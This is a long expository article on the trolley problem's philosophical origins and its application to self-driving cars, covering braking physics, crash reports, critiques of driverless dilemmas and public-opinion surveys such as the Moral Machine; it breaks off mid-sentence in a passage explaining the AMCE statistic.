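# The trolley problem, self-driving cars and general intelligence

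## The trolley problem and how it reached self-driving cars

The trolley problem is a family of thought experiments in moral philosophy in which someone can save several people only by an act that kills another. The English philosopher Philippa Foot published the first of them in 1967, and the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the problem its name and several of its best-known variants. In the 2010s, as companies tested self-driving cars, engineers and journalists applied the problem to software, asking what a car should do when it cannot avoid hitting someone. Researchers have since used similar cases to score machines on moral judgement, which raises the question of whether a machine that handles them well must be intelligent in some general way.

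### Foot's tram

Foot (1967) wrote *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* about abortion and used the tram only as an illustration. Her target was the doctrine of double effect, a principle that Catholic moralists used. The doctrine distinguishes what a person intends, either as an end or as a means to it, from what the person merely foresees as a side effect. It sometimes permits causing a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to aim at that same harm. *According to Whose Morals?* (2025), an article on law and self-driving cars, lists the usual four conditions: the act is good or neutral in itself, the agent does not intend the harm, the harm is not the means to the good, and the reason for acting is serious enough to be proportionate to the harm.

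Foot compared the driver of a runaway tram with a judge facing rioters. The driver can only choose between two narrow tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one, and anyone on the track he takes will certainly die. The rioters hold five hostages and demand a culprit for some crime. Nobody knows who committed it, but the judge could frame an innocent man and have him executed. Both the driver and the judge can save five people by killing one, yet most people think the driver should steer towards the one workman and would be appalled if the judge framed the innocent man.

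Double effect explains this. The driver does not need the man to die. If the man found a foothold on the tunnel wall and survived, that would be a better outcome, and the driver would not, as Foot put it, leap off and finish him with a crowbar. The judge's plan, by contrast, works only if his man dies.

Foot had once found such arguments conclusive. By 1967 she had changed her mind, partly because of a case in which doctors could save five patients by making a gas, but doing so would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom they cannot move. His death would be purely a side effect, so the doctrine of double effect should permit making the gas, yet it still seems wrong. Foot instead distinguished negative duties, to refrain from injuring people, from positive duties, to bring them aid, and held that negative duties are generally stricter. The tram driver will injure someone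 whichever way he steers, so two negative duties conflict and he should do the least injury he can. The judge and the doctors would be injuring someone in order to aid others, so the larger number saved does not settle the matter.

Even the view that one should save the greater number was disputed from the start. Foot took it as obvious that a doctor with just enough of a scarce drug to save either one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each should save the five. G. E. M. Anscombe replied in the same issue of the *Oxford Review* that a doctor who gave it all to the one would wrong nobody, since none of the five could claim he was owed the drug.

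### Thomson's switch, footbridge and loop

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, returned to a puzzle she had first written about in 1976 and changed the case so that Foot's solution no longer worked. In her version, the driver has fainted, and a bystander is standing next to a switch that would send the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one workman. If the bystander does nothing, she fails to save five people but kills nobody. On Foot's account, throwing the switch would be inflicting an injury to bring aid, as in the judge's case, so she ought to leave it alone, but Thomson thought it clear that she may throw it.

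In another case, a surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs. A healthy young man in for a check-up has the right blood type but declines to help. Everybody Thomson asked said that the surgeon may not cut him up. Thomson used the name "trolley problem" for the question of why the bystander may turn the trolley when the surgeon may not operate.

The footbridge case sharpens the contrast because it keeps the trolley. You are standing on a bridge over the track beside a very heavy man. If you push him off, his body will stop the trolley and the five will live. Again, everybody Thomson asked said no to pushing him. She relied on conversations rather than a survey, but *According to Whose Morals?* also notes that many people find the push morally worse than the switch, though the same number of people die. Simple moral theories have trouble explaining this difference. A rule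 that only counts deaths allows both acts, and a flat ban on killing forbids both, so neither matches what most people think.

A natural reply is that the pusher uses the heavy man as a mere means, while the bystander would be delighted to find the side track empty. Thomson's loop case is aimed at that reply. Here the side track curves back round to the main line, so that the trolley would go on to hit the five from the other end, except that the one man on the loop is heavy enough to stop it. The bystander now needs him there just as much as the surgeon needs a donor. Thomson could not believe that an extra stretch of track made a major moral difference, and concluded that "using someone" cannot be the explanation. (The argument is only as strong as that judgement. She noted herself that some people feel more uneasy about the loop.)

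Thomson's own answer appealed to rights. The bystander makes something that already threatens five people threaten one instead, and turning a trolley does not in itself infringe anyone's rights. Pushing a man off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt. Thomson admitted that it was not clear to her why morality should contain exactly this exemption. In 2008 she went further and gave up the judgement that the bystander may turn the trolley at all, as Hölzer (2025) points out in *Enter Technico*.

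A *moral dilemma* here means a choice in which every available option violates a serious moral claim. In 1985, Thomson suspected that the bystander who rightly throws the switch still wrongs the one workman, because the workman never volunteered his life. On this view, a choice can have a permissible option and still leave someone with a complaint.

### From trolleys to cars

Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, traces the link between the trolley problem and self-driving cars back to 1996, when the philosopher Frances Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance. Its makers had to program it either always to rush dying patients to hospital, even if that meant running into pedestrians, or never to do so. In 2009, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen suggested in their book *Moral Machines* that driverless trains might create real trolley cases.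 In October 2013, the philosopher Patrick Lin described the switch and push cases in *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, an article in *The Atlantic*, and argued that programmers would have to face such choices even if human drivers never do.

Lin's (2016) argument in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* rests mainly on timing. People forgive a driver who swerves the wrong way in a second of panic, but a programmer makes the choice at a desk, perhaps a year earlier. Lin concluded that a court could construe a resulting death as premeditated homicide if the programmer foresaw it, and as gross negligence if not.

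Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher in Virginia, supplied the engineering premise in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014). He argued that even a car with perfect sensors and negligible reaction time will sometimes crash. For example, a car waiting at a red light, boxed in by other cars, can't get out of the way if a distracted truck driver comes up behind it and fails to stop. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, meaning that a collision will happen whatever the car does next.

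The standard example goes roughly like this. A self-driving car's brakes fail while five pedestrians are crossing ahead, and the only way to miss them is to swerve into a barrier, which will kill the passenger. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) uses a version with a group of pedestrians and a barrier. The dilemma resembles Thomson's switch case, except that the person who would die by being hit is replaced by the passenger, who may well have bought the car.

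Other versions stay closer to the originals. In one of Lin's, a human driver is about to run over five people when the car's crash-avoidance system takes control and swerves, killing a sixth. This keeps the original contrast between killing and letting die but puts the manufacturer in the bystander's place. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, whose book Hölzer reviews, adapted the footbridge case into one they themselves call "somewhat far-fetched". An empty car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to steer a tiny vehicle with one passenger into its path.

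Newspapers picked up the comparison around 2015, and the Moral Machine, an online survey of people worldwide about whom a car should spare, published its results in 2018. Objections came early too. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, addressed nine, including that such crashes are too rare to matter. He replied that any risk raises ethical questions, and driving always carries some risk. For example, a driver who edges over the centre line to give a cyclist room moves risk from one person to another. He considered the trolley problem simpler than driving because it involves one decision with known consequences, while a car's software relies on guesses about nearly everything. Nyholm adds that philosophy teachers tell students to ignore legal and moral responsibility, which nobody can do after a real crash.

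### How a self-driving car works

A self-driving car does all the driving itself, at least within a set area and conditions, with no human driver ready to take over. Broadly, its software repeats three jobs.

In the perception stage, cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and ultrasonic sensors feed data to neural networks, which identify lanes, kerbs, vehicles and people. The prediction stage estimates what the vehicles and people will do next, such as whether a woman at a crossing will step out or wait. In the planning stage, the trajectory planner generates possible paths for the car many times a second and picks one using a cost function, a formula that scores each path on things such as closeness to other vehicles, harsh braking and the chance of a collision. Some newer designs train one network to do much of this in a single step, but the output is still a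 path.

The moral question enters through the cost function. Goodall wrote down a primitive version for crashes:

$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

Here X is the set of outcomes that might follow from one path, P is the probability of each outcome if the car takes that path, and s is how bad the outcome would be. The sum is the path's *risk*, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm expected from it. In Lin's best-known example, a school bus carrying 28 children and a driver comes round a bend on a narrow cliff road, partly in your lane. If each of the 30 people involved, including you, has a one-in-three chance of dying in a collision, hitting the bus would cause ten expected deaths. Driving off the cliff would kill only you, so a car choosing the path with the lowest risk would drive off the cliff.

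Goodall thought the probabilities were the hardest part technically and the severity function was the hardest part morally. People have to choose the numbers in the severity function, because no sensor can measure how many broken legs equal a death or whether a passenger should count for more than a stranger.

How much of this falls to the machine depends on its level of automation, usually measured on a scale from 0 to 5 set by the engineering body SAE. At level 0 the human does everything, and at level 1 the car helps with one task, such as keeping its distance. At level 2, which includes Tesla's Autopilot, the car steers and controls its speed while the human keeps watching the road. A level 3 car drives itself in some conditions but can alert the human to take back control. A level 4 car needs no human in the conditions it is designed for, and a level 5 car would need none in any conditions.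 Even a level 3 car is unlikely to be able to hand over control in time in an emergency. Lin cites simulator experiments in which drivers needed up to 40 seconds to regain their grasp of the situation, while a typical accident allows one or two.

A level 4 system is limited to its operational design domain, which is the roads, speeds and weather its makers built it for. Hölzer warns against assuming that a car able to drive itself in one domain can do so in others.

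Any domain also has a *long tail* of many kinds of traffic situation that are each rare but that together come up regularly for a large fleet. Software that learns from examples has few of these to learn from. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. According to LaCroix, the software kept changing its classification of her and made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The car should have stopped, so the case posed no moral puzzle. Most of the long tail is probably like this, and trolley-style cases, if they exist, are a small part of it.

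### Three questions

Two more terms matter for what people hope to learn from such cases. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test cases with a metric, used to compare systems. Some benchmarks now use trolley problems. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) turns them into 98 small simulated worlds. *General intelligence* is the ability to perform well across a wide range of tasks, including new ones and ones a system was not built for, though definitions compete.

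Arguments about trolleys and cars often conflate three questions: whether cars on real roads ever meet such dilemmas, whether handling them would require a car to reason about ethics or only to follow rules set in advance, and whether handling them well would be evidence of general intelligence.

The answers to these questions can differ. Dilemmas might occur occasionally, yet braking hard and staying in the lane could still be the best policy in all of them. A car might need real moral judgement about traffic and still be unable to do anything but drive. A language model might answer every trolley case the way most people do without being able to drive a car.

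## When a road collision is a genuine moral dilemma

A crash can be terrible and still leave the car nothing to choose. To count as a moral dilemma, a collision has to meet four conditions at the same moment:

1. The car cannot avoid a collision, however well it brakes and steers.
2. It can physically reach at least two different paths.
3. The paths would seriously harm different people.
4. The software can detect all of this early enough to act on it.

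Most crashes don't meet all of these conditions. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg could have stopped, so that collision was avoidable. Goodall's car, boxed in at a red light with a truck approaching from behind, has no second path. A car that must hit either a hedge or an empty parked van has two paths but no victim on either.

Iagnemma (2018), in *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong*, listed similar conditions for human drivers. The driver must notice the danger in time to consider alternatives, have only one other path, which also ends in a fatal collision, and still be able to steer onto that path. He called this combination "vanishingly unlikely". He gave no figure, and as an industry executive he had an interest in the answer, but the physics of tyres mostly supports his claim.

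### Braking and steering in the last ten metres

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 10 m ahead. The software needs 0.2 seconds to detect her and respond, and the tyres have enough grip to change the car's velocity by 8 m/s every second, by braking or turning. During the delay the car covers 2.8 m, which leaves 7.2 m.

If the car puts all its grip into braking, its speed when it reaches her is

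$$v = \sqrt{13.9^2 - 2 \times 8 \times 7.2} \approx 8.8 \text{ m/s}$$

or about 32 km/h. If it puts all its grip into steering, it doesn't slow down, so it reaches her in 7.2 / 13.9 ≈ 0.52 seconds. In that time it moves sideways by

$$y = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 8 \times 0.52^2 \approx 1.1 \text{ m}$$

A typical car is about 1.8 m wide and a person about half a metre. If she is standing in front of the middle of the bonnet, the car has to move about 1.15 m to miss her, so it would still clip her, and at full speed. Even this overstates what steering can do, because it assumes that the full sideways force arrives the instant the wheels turn. The car could also split its grip equally between the two:

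| Use of the tyres' grip | Sideways movement | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| All braking | 0 m | 32 km/h |
| Split equally | 1.0 m | 38 km/h |
| All steering | 1.1 m | 50 km/h |

Braking and turning trade off because they draw on the same limited grip. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, explains that a car that demands too much grip starts to skid, and a skidding tyre grips less well than a rolling one. Davnall also quotes research by Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander, who found that a pedestrian's risk of dying is more than five times higher at 50 km/h than at 30 km/h. So full braking greatly improves the pedestrian's chances, while full steering moves the car about a metre to the side.

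Swerving a metre is sometimes enough to avoid someone in the road, for instance if she is at the very edge of the car's path. But she is usually the only person the car can hit first. The car can't get to a man on the pavement three metres to the side before it reaches her, so he isn't an alternative victim. In practice, the car's only sensible option is to brake.

The distance a car needs to stop grows roughly with the square of its speed, while the distance it needs to steer around someone grows only in proportion to speed. With the same delay and grip, a car at 50 km/h can stop for anyone who appears more than about 15 m ahead and can steer around anyone more than about 10 m ahead. Steering can save someone whom braking can't only if they appear between those distances. At 30 km/h both distances are about 6 m, so there is no such range. At 100 km/h the range is from about 20 m to 54 m.

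On town streets, then, the first two conditions are hard to meet together, because by the time a slow car can no longer stop, it can no longer steer clear either. They are easier to meet together on fast roads, which have fewer pedestrians. Even there, a swerve creates a dilemma only if somebody is in its path and no other path is empty.

Davnall goes further and argues that braking in a straight line is always the least risky choice when only one vehicle is involved. A swerving car may spin and take the impact on its side, where it protects its occupants poorly. Davnall cites one set of figures in which a driver's risk of death in a 30 mph impact is 3 per cent from the front and 25 per cent from the side. Pedestrians may also jump back into the path of the swerve. Andrew Chatham, a Google engineer, had already said in 2016 that the answer is almost always to "slam on the brakes".

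"Always" seems too strong for fast roads, where the calculations allow for a lane change. Davnall also excludes crashes between vehicles, and admits that an oncoming truck is a much harder case. But her argument covers most of the popular examples, including failed brakes. Modern brakes rarely fail without warning, and a self-driving car can monitor its own and stay parked when they need servicing.

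A Waymo car faced a real version of the braking example in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. A child stepped into the road from behind a tall SUV during morning drop-off at an elementary school. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child. Using its own model, Waymo estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reported that Waymo had told the regulator the injuries were minor. Neither account suggests that the car had to choose between hitting the child and hitting someone else. If the car did anything wrong, it did so before the child appeared, by passing a parked SUV outside a school at 17 mph.

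### Whether such cases occur and whether a car could recognise one

Philosophers still disagree about whether the trolley comparison is useful (Nyholm, 2023). The bluntest critics are psychologists and engineers. In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, De Freitas and colleagues (2020) called arguments from driverless dilemmas too contrived to be of practical use and said they should not inform engineering or policy. In *How Safe Are Driverless Cars?*, Ludden divides their case into three claims: the dilemmas hardly ever occur, nobody could perceive one in real time, and engineers could not program a response to one.

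Anthony and De Freitas (2019), in *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs*, wrote that there is no evidence of human drivers facing an instant choice between two fatal outcomes with no alternative. Some cases at least resemble this. Science Focus' *Could your self-driving car choose to kill you?* describes a bus driver in Franschhoek, South Africa, who swerved to avoid two cyclists and crashed, and asks whether he had another option. The same doubt applies to any such case, because investigators can see the path a driver took but have to reconstruct the alternatives.

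*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) responds to the objection that such dilemmas are rare by arguing that even unlikely events will happen once there are millions of self-driving cars. That is right, but how often these dilemmas will happen depends on the chance of one per mile, which neither side has measured.

The philosopher Geoff Keeling gives the most careful defence of trolley cases in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019). He sets out the opposing argument from rarity as follows: trolley cases bear on dilemmas in which somebody must come to harm and the car has to decide who; cars will not face such dilemmas; therefore trolley cases are irrelevant to the design of cars.

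One reply is that self-driving cars will sometimes face such dilemmas. Keeling gives the example of a car on a two-lane bridge when a bus swerves into its lane, so that the car must hit either the bus or the side of the bridge. He also reports an objection from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich that a car is unlikely to be going too fast to avoid a collision and still have enough control to make a meaningful choice. The figures above support Himmelreich's objection for a car at 30 km/h, but at 100 km/h there is a longer stretch of road in which a car can't stop but can still steer.

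Keeling then argues that even if cars never meet trolley cases, the conclusion doesn't follow. It also requires the premise that a type of case is relevant only if cars will meet it, which Keeling thinks is false. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles have no size and collide perfectly elastically. No real gas is like this, yet the law helps predict how real gases behave. Similarly, an imaginary case can isolate one feature of an act and show whether that feature affects what is permissible.

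Keeling's best example involves a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car could brake and let him slide into them, or accelerate into him, which would kill him but deflect the skid. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to ram him. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, so something else must matter too, perhaps the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

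He uses this example against De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez, who wrote in a 2019 draft that avoiding harm is the main safety goal of any driver. This is a little unfair, because a main safety goal need not be the only thing that makes an act right or wrong, and they could agree that a car shouldn't ram motorcyclists. But the example works against a planner whose cost function counts only expected injuries, and an engineer might well write one.

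Keeling is right that rarity doesn't make trolley cases useless for working out what a car's designers should value. But Keeling's reply gives no evidence that cars meet such cases, and on that question the critics still have the stronger argument. The comparison with gases is also limited, because physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal law, but nobody has a comparable way to check how far a verdict about an imaginary skid applies to a real one.

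The claim about perception is a strong objection to only some dilemmas. Anthony and De Freitas point out that a car is unlikely to detect personal details such as someone's profession. Davnall adds that the car would need constant access to databases about everyone nearby to learn them, which would be an enormous invasion of privacy. Even counting people is difficult, because those at the front of a group hide those behind. But for a dilemma to arise, the software needs to detect only one person in each path, and any self-driving car that tracks pedestrians can often do that.

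A self-driving car may be unable to act on a dilemma because in half a second at town speeds there is little it can usefully do except brake. This is a better reason for doubt than Ludden's, which is that human drivers react automatically, with a foot on the brake before they are aware of the danger. Ludden is right about human drivers, who have no time for moral reflection in half a second. But the people who design a self-driving car can think about such cases for months beforehand, as Lin pointed out, and half a second is long enough for a computer to carry out the policy they choose.

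Iagnemma objects to describing these choices as being between two paths, because a car with sensors on all sides will almost always have many paths available. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a 2023 review of survey studies, also concludes that dilemmas with only two options give people unrealistic expectations. Iagnemma is right about a car three seconds before a collision, but in the last half second the number of useful paths may fall to one. A car can therefore go from many options to one without ever having exactly two.

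### Planning, responsibility and risk

Other critics accept that unavoidable crashes will happen. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids (2016) argue that it would be irresponsible to give a car no plan for them. Their only objection is that the trolley problem is not a good guide to that plan.

Nyholm and Smids give the example of a self-driving car with five passengers. A heavy truck leaves its lane and heads straight for them. The collision will kill all five unless the car swerves onto the pavement, where it will kill an elderly pedestrian. This resembles Thomson's switch case, with a truck in place of the trolley, but they find three differences.

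One difference is who decides and when. The bystander at the switch is alone, has seconds to act and knows only a few facts. Engineers, lawyers, regulators and others decide together how to program a car, and they can plan well ahead and consider anything they think relevant. Nyholm and Smids suggest in a note that this difference might justify using different principles in the two cases. Minimising expected deaths can seem more reasonable as a policy for a fleet than as a way to judge one frightened driver.

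Trolley cases also set aside questions of responsibility. Nyholm and Smids quote the philosopher Allen Wood, who observed that in real life the law would forbid a bystander to touch the switch and would hold her criminally responsible for any death she caused. They think Wood goes too far in dismissing trolley cases altogether, but they insist that planning for real crashes requires settling who is responsible for what.

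The remaining difference is risk. In the truck case, the car's software can't determine how heavy the truck's load is, how slippery the road is or whether the truck driver is about to brake. It also can't predict whether the pedestrian will step aside, or how well he would withstand being hit. Many people would object to a swerve that was certain to kill him, but Nyholm and Smids expect many to accept a 1 per cent chance of killing him in order to save five passengers. They think reasoning about risks is categorically different from reasoning about known outcomes.

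Keeling replies to these objections that trolley cases were never meant to provide the whole answer. If letting someone die matters morally, it still matters when other things, such as responsibility, matter too. To deal with risk, he uses standard decision theory, in which the car should choose the act with the highest expected utility. The calculation is like Goodall's, except that it multiplies the probability of each outcome by how good the outcome is, rather than how bad. Keeling says that trolley cases help to settle how good each outcome is, and that a designer needs these values whether or not the outcomes are certain.

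Using Nyholm and Smids' numbers, suppose that staying in the lane is certain to kill the five passengers. Give their deaths a total moral weight of 5 and the pedestrian's death a weight of *k*. If swerving has a probability *p* of killing him, the car should swerve only when *pk* is less than 5. Someone who thinks it wrong to swerve when his death is certain, but acceptable when the chance is 1 per cent, must therefore set *k* above 5 and below 500. A value such as 20 meets both conditions, so the two judgements are consistent and Keeling's framework can express them.

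The trolley verdict establishes only that *k* is more than 5, but a planner needs the actual number. By the same sum, a car with *k* at 20 would swerve at a 10 per cent chance of killing him, while a car with *k* at 200 would swerve at 1 per cent but not at 10. The standard trolley case can't distinguish these two cars, because neither would swerve when his death is certain.

Davnall doubts that values and risks can be separated. She borrows the legal scholar Barbara Fried's example of a city deciding whether to build a stadium. The argument there is over how much to spend on safety, not whether football is worth a builder's life, so risk is part of the moral question from the start. Nyholm and Smids also ask why exposing someone to danger might wrong him even if he comes to no harm. Keeling defines outcomes broadly enough to include facts about the act itself, so he could count this wrong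 as part of the outcome. But then risk would be part of the values he hoped to settle without it.

The critics also have a point about responsibility that Keeling's reply doesn't fully answer. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, starts by assuming that one should divert the trolley to save five people. He still concludes that a self-driving car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path unless it can do so without imposing risks on others, because of how moral and legal responsibilities are distributed on the road. If Lawlor is right, taking account of these responsibilities, which trolley cases leave out, can reverse the verdict. Even then, Keeling can say that the trolley case identified something relevant, but a designer who copied its answer would make the car swerve when it should not.

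### Decisions under partial observation

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, begins from the mathematics that she expected self-driving cars to use. A partially observed Markov decision process is a model of an agent that must act again and again without seeing the full state of its surroundings. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every observation. A policy maps each belief to an action. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, which in standard notation is

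$$V^{\pi}(b_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; b_0, \pi\right]$$

where *b*₀ is the starting belief, π is the policy, *r* is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Like Goodall, Roff argues that the trolley case involves a single decision with known results, while a car has to guess at the results. She adds that the car has to decide again and again. A system that learns from rewards would also need hundreds or thousands of practice dilemmas, and somebody would have to label the right action in each. Philosophers don't agree on the labels, and "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help". Roff concludes that applying the trolley problem to cars is a fallacy.

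Her point about sequences is the most useful of these, as the example of the pedestrian behind the van shows. A car that assigns even a small probability to someone stepping out can slow to 30 km/h before it reaches the van. It then needs about 6 m to stop, so it won't hit a pedestrian who appears 10 m ahead. Most of the morally important decisions in driving are made in the seconds before anyone is in the way, as Himmelreich also argues about ordinary driving.

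A series of good decisions can still end badly, though. The truck may cross the centre line whatever the car did beforehand, after which every sequence of actions may lead to a collision. Partial observation makes that moment harder to recognise, but it can still occur. Somebody also has to choose the reward, including how bad hitting a pedestrian is compared with hitting a truck. Roff accepts this and says that the choice of objectives deserves far more attention than the trolley problem gets.

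Some philosophers have proposed algorithms that take a trolley case as input and return the permitted acts. Derek Leben's version compares everyone's chances of survival and picks the act that gives the worst-off person the best chance. Keeling concedes that cars can't use such algorithms, because they won't have reliable survival probabilities and because their software relies more on learned networks than on explicit moral rules. He calls the objection decisive against this use.

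He instead defends a distinction between a procedure for making decisions and an account of what makes them right. Trolley cases might help engineers and philosophers work out what a car should value, even if its software never runs anything like a trolley problem. This claim is much more modest than the one that made driverless dilemmas famous, but it survives Roff's objections, because the people who write the reward function she describes need some account of what makes decisions right.

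Keeling also answers the political objection that society, not moral philosophers, should choose the values built into a car. He agrees that a solution needs broad public acceptance but doubts that acceptance is enough, since a majority could endorse an immoral rule.

### What the crash reports contain

In the United States, a standing order has required companies since 2021 to report certain crashes involving automated driving to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Each report can include a short narrative of what happened. If driverless cars were choosing between victims, these narratives would be an obvious place to look for evidence.

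None of seven narratives about Waymo cars, five of them from June to September 2026, describes such a dilemma. The closest to Nyholm and Smids' truck example is a crash in Los Angeles on 26 July 2026. According to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, a passenger car hit a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow lines and struck the front left of a Waymo. The pedestrian was seriously injured, and one of the Waymo's two riders went to hospital. As in the example, an oncoming vehicle entered the Waymo's lane, but the account mentions no bystander whom the Waymo could have hit instead.

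The other six resemble trolley cases even less. The Machine Record describes a Waymo in Miami Beach that had stopped to yield to a pedestrian when another car, making a U-turn, knocked down a cyclist and sent the bicycle into the Waymo. In Las Vegas, an SUV hit a Waymo that was slowing for a stop sign. In Scottsdale and Atlanta, drivers ran into Waymo cars waiting at red lights. Two more reports to NHTSA describe Waymo cars that stopped for pedestrians at crosswalks and were hit from behind.

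In a similar fatal collision in Dallas in August 2026, the danger came from another driver. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reported, citing police, that a car struck a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

Seven narratives are a small, unsystematic sample, so they can't show that dilemmas never happen. A search of every report would be better evidence, but it could still miss dilemmas. The companies write the narratives, and these seven describe movements and impacts but not the paths that the planner generated and rejected. A car could in principle choose between two people and the report would still read like one of an ordinary collision, so settling the question would require the planner's own logs.

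A broader review, *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026), examined NHTSA crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and California records of test cars handing back control. It identified errors in perceiving and classifying objects as the main kind of technical failure. A car that misclassifies a pedestrian has failed before it could face a choice between people. The review's details need checking, because it contains slips such as placing Herzberg's death in October 2018 instead of March.

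### A milder trade-off in Denver

Cars do regularly meet a weaker kind of conflict, in which protecting one person slightly raises the risk to another. In Denver on 27 August 2026, for example, a Waymo with nobody inside had stopped at an intersection, and another vehicle had stopped behind it. A third driver hit that vehicle and pushed it into the Waymo. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, reported that the Waymo had been yielding to a pedestrian, according to the company, and that the driver who caused the crash was cited for following too closely. Nobody was seriously injured.

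Stopping protected the pedestrian but exposed the people behind to a small risk of a rear-end collision. The Waymo was empty, so all of that risk fell on people in other vehicles. The car moved risk from one person to another, as Goodall's driver does when giving a cyclist room.

This isn't a dilemma. When the Waymo stopped, no collision was unavoidable, and the possible harms were very unequal, since a car can kill a pedestrian at speeds that would only dent another car. Responsibility also counts against calling it a dilemma, because drivers have a duty to leave enough space to stop, and the police held the last driver to it. A trolley case would have left out this duty, which does much to settle who has a complaint against whom.

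A planner still has to decide how early and how hard to brake when someone might step into the road. Braking late and hard gives the driver behind less time to react, but braking early and gently for every person near a kerb would slow the whole street. The available figures suggest that Waymo's cars manage this fairly well. *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that other vehicles ran into the back of driverless Waymo cars 40 per cent less often than into the back of human-driven cars in the same areas. That rate covers all rear-end crashes, so it doesn't show how many resulted from yielding to pedestrians.

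## What people say the car should do

Whoever writes a car's cost function has to decide how bad each outcome is. Keeling doubted that public opinion could settle this, but manufacturers have to sell the car and regulators have to defend it, so both need to know what people would accept. Since 2015, psychologists have used versions of the trolley problem to find out.

### Approving of a car and buying it

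Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys between June and November 2015. They recruited US residents through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid each 25 cents. These participants don't necessarily represent the country. The researchers discarded the answers of about one in ten, who failed an easy question about the scene they had just read, such as how many pedestrians were on the road.

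In the first survey, 76 per cent of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Their median answer for the most moral way to program a car was 85, on a scale from 0 (always protect the passenger) to 100 (minimise the number of deaths). The second survey varied the number of pedestrians from one to 100. Only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved and was already strong when that number was five.

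The third survey asked 259 people to imagine a family member in the car with them. On average they still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the scale for morality. But when they rated how likely they were to buy such a car, from 1 to 100, the median was 19, against 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. (A score of 50 isn't high either, so part of the reluctance probably applied to any self-driving car.)

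In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that killed the car's passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as an algorithm for other people's cars, but only 33 as one to buy.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Most people seem to agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, yet each buyer is tempted by a car that protects its owner. Governments often solve such problems by making everyone cooperate, but in the last survey the median likelihood of buying a car fell from 59 to 21 when the government required it to minimise deaths. The researchers concluded that such a rule could cause more deaths than it prevented, by delaying the switch to safer cars.

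This argument is stronger if dilemmas are as rare as the physics of braking suggests. The choice of algorithm would then save very few lives, while a delay would allow ordinary crashes that self-driving cars would have avoided. The argument's weak point is its evidence about what people would buy. People were predicting whether they would buy a product that wasn't yet for sale, just after imagining it killing them. The researchers warned that these attitudes might not last. Many people now use self-driving cars as taxis, and they don't choose between algorithms when they hail one.

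### The Moral Machine

Surveys of a few hundred people can test only one or two features of a dilemma at a time. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) avoided this limit by using a public website that many people shared online. The site opened in June 2016, and by December 2017 about 2.3 million users in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions.

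In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have suddenly failed. The user sees a picture of what happens if the car stays on course and another of what happens if it swerves, and clicks on the outcome they think is better. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. Swerving into a barrier kills the three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The user can't choose to toss a coin or declare the outcomes equally bad.

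The website built these scenes from 20 characters, with one to five on each side, and varied nine features:

- humans or pets
- more or fewer characters
- young or old
- women or men
- fit or less fit
- higher or lower social status
- crossing legally or illegally
- pedestrians or passengers
- staying on course or swerving

Each session had 13 dilemmas. Two focused on each of the first six features in the list, and one was completely random. The last three features varied across all the dilemmas without being the focus of any. This gave about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

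### How the AMCE works

To separate the effects of nine features, the researchers calculated an *average marginal component effect* (AMCE) for each. This is the average change in the chance that people spare a character when one feature, such as age, changes. The average covers all the combinations of the other features. When the website shows every combination equally often, the AMCE for age is simply

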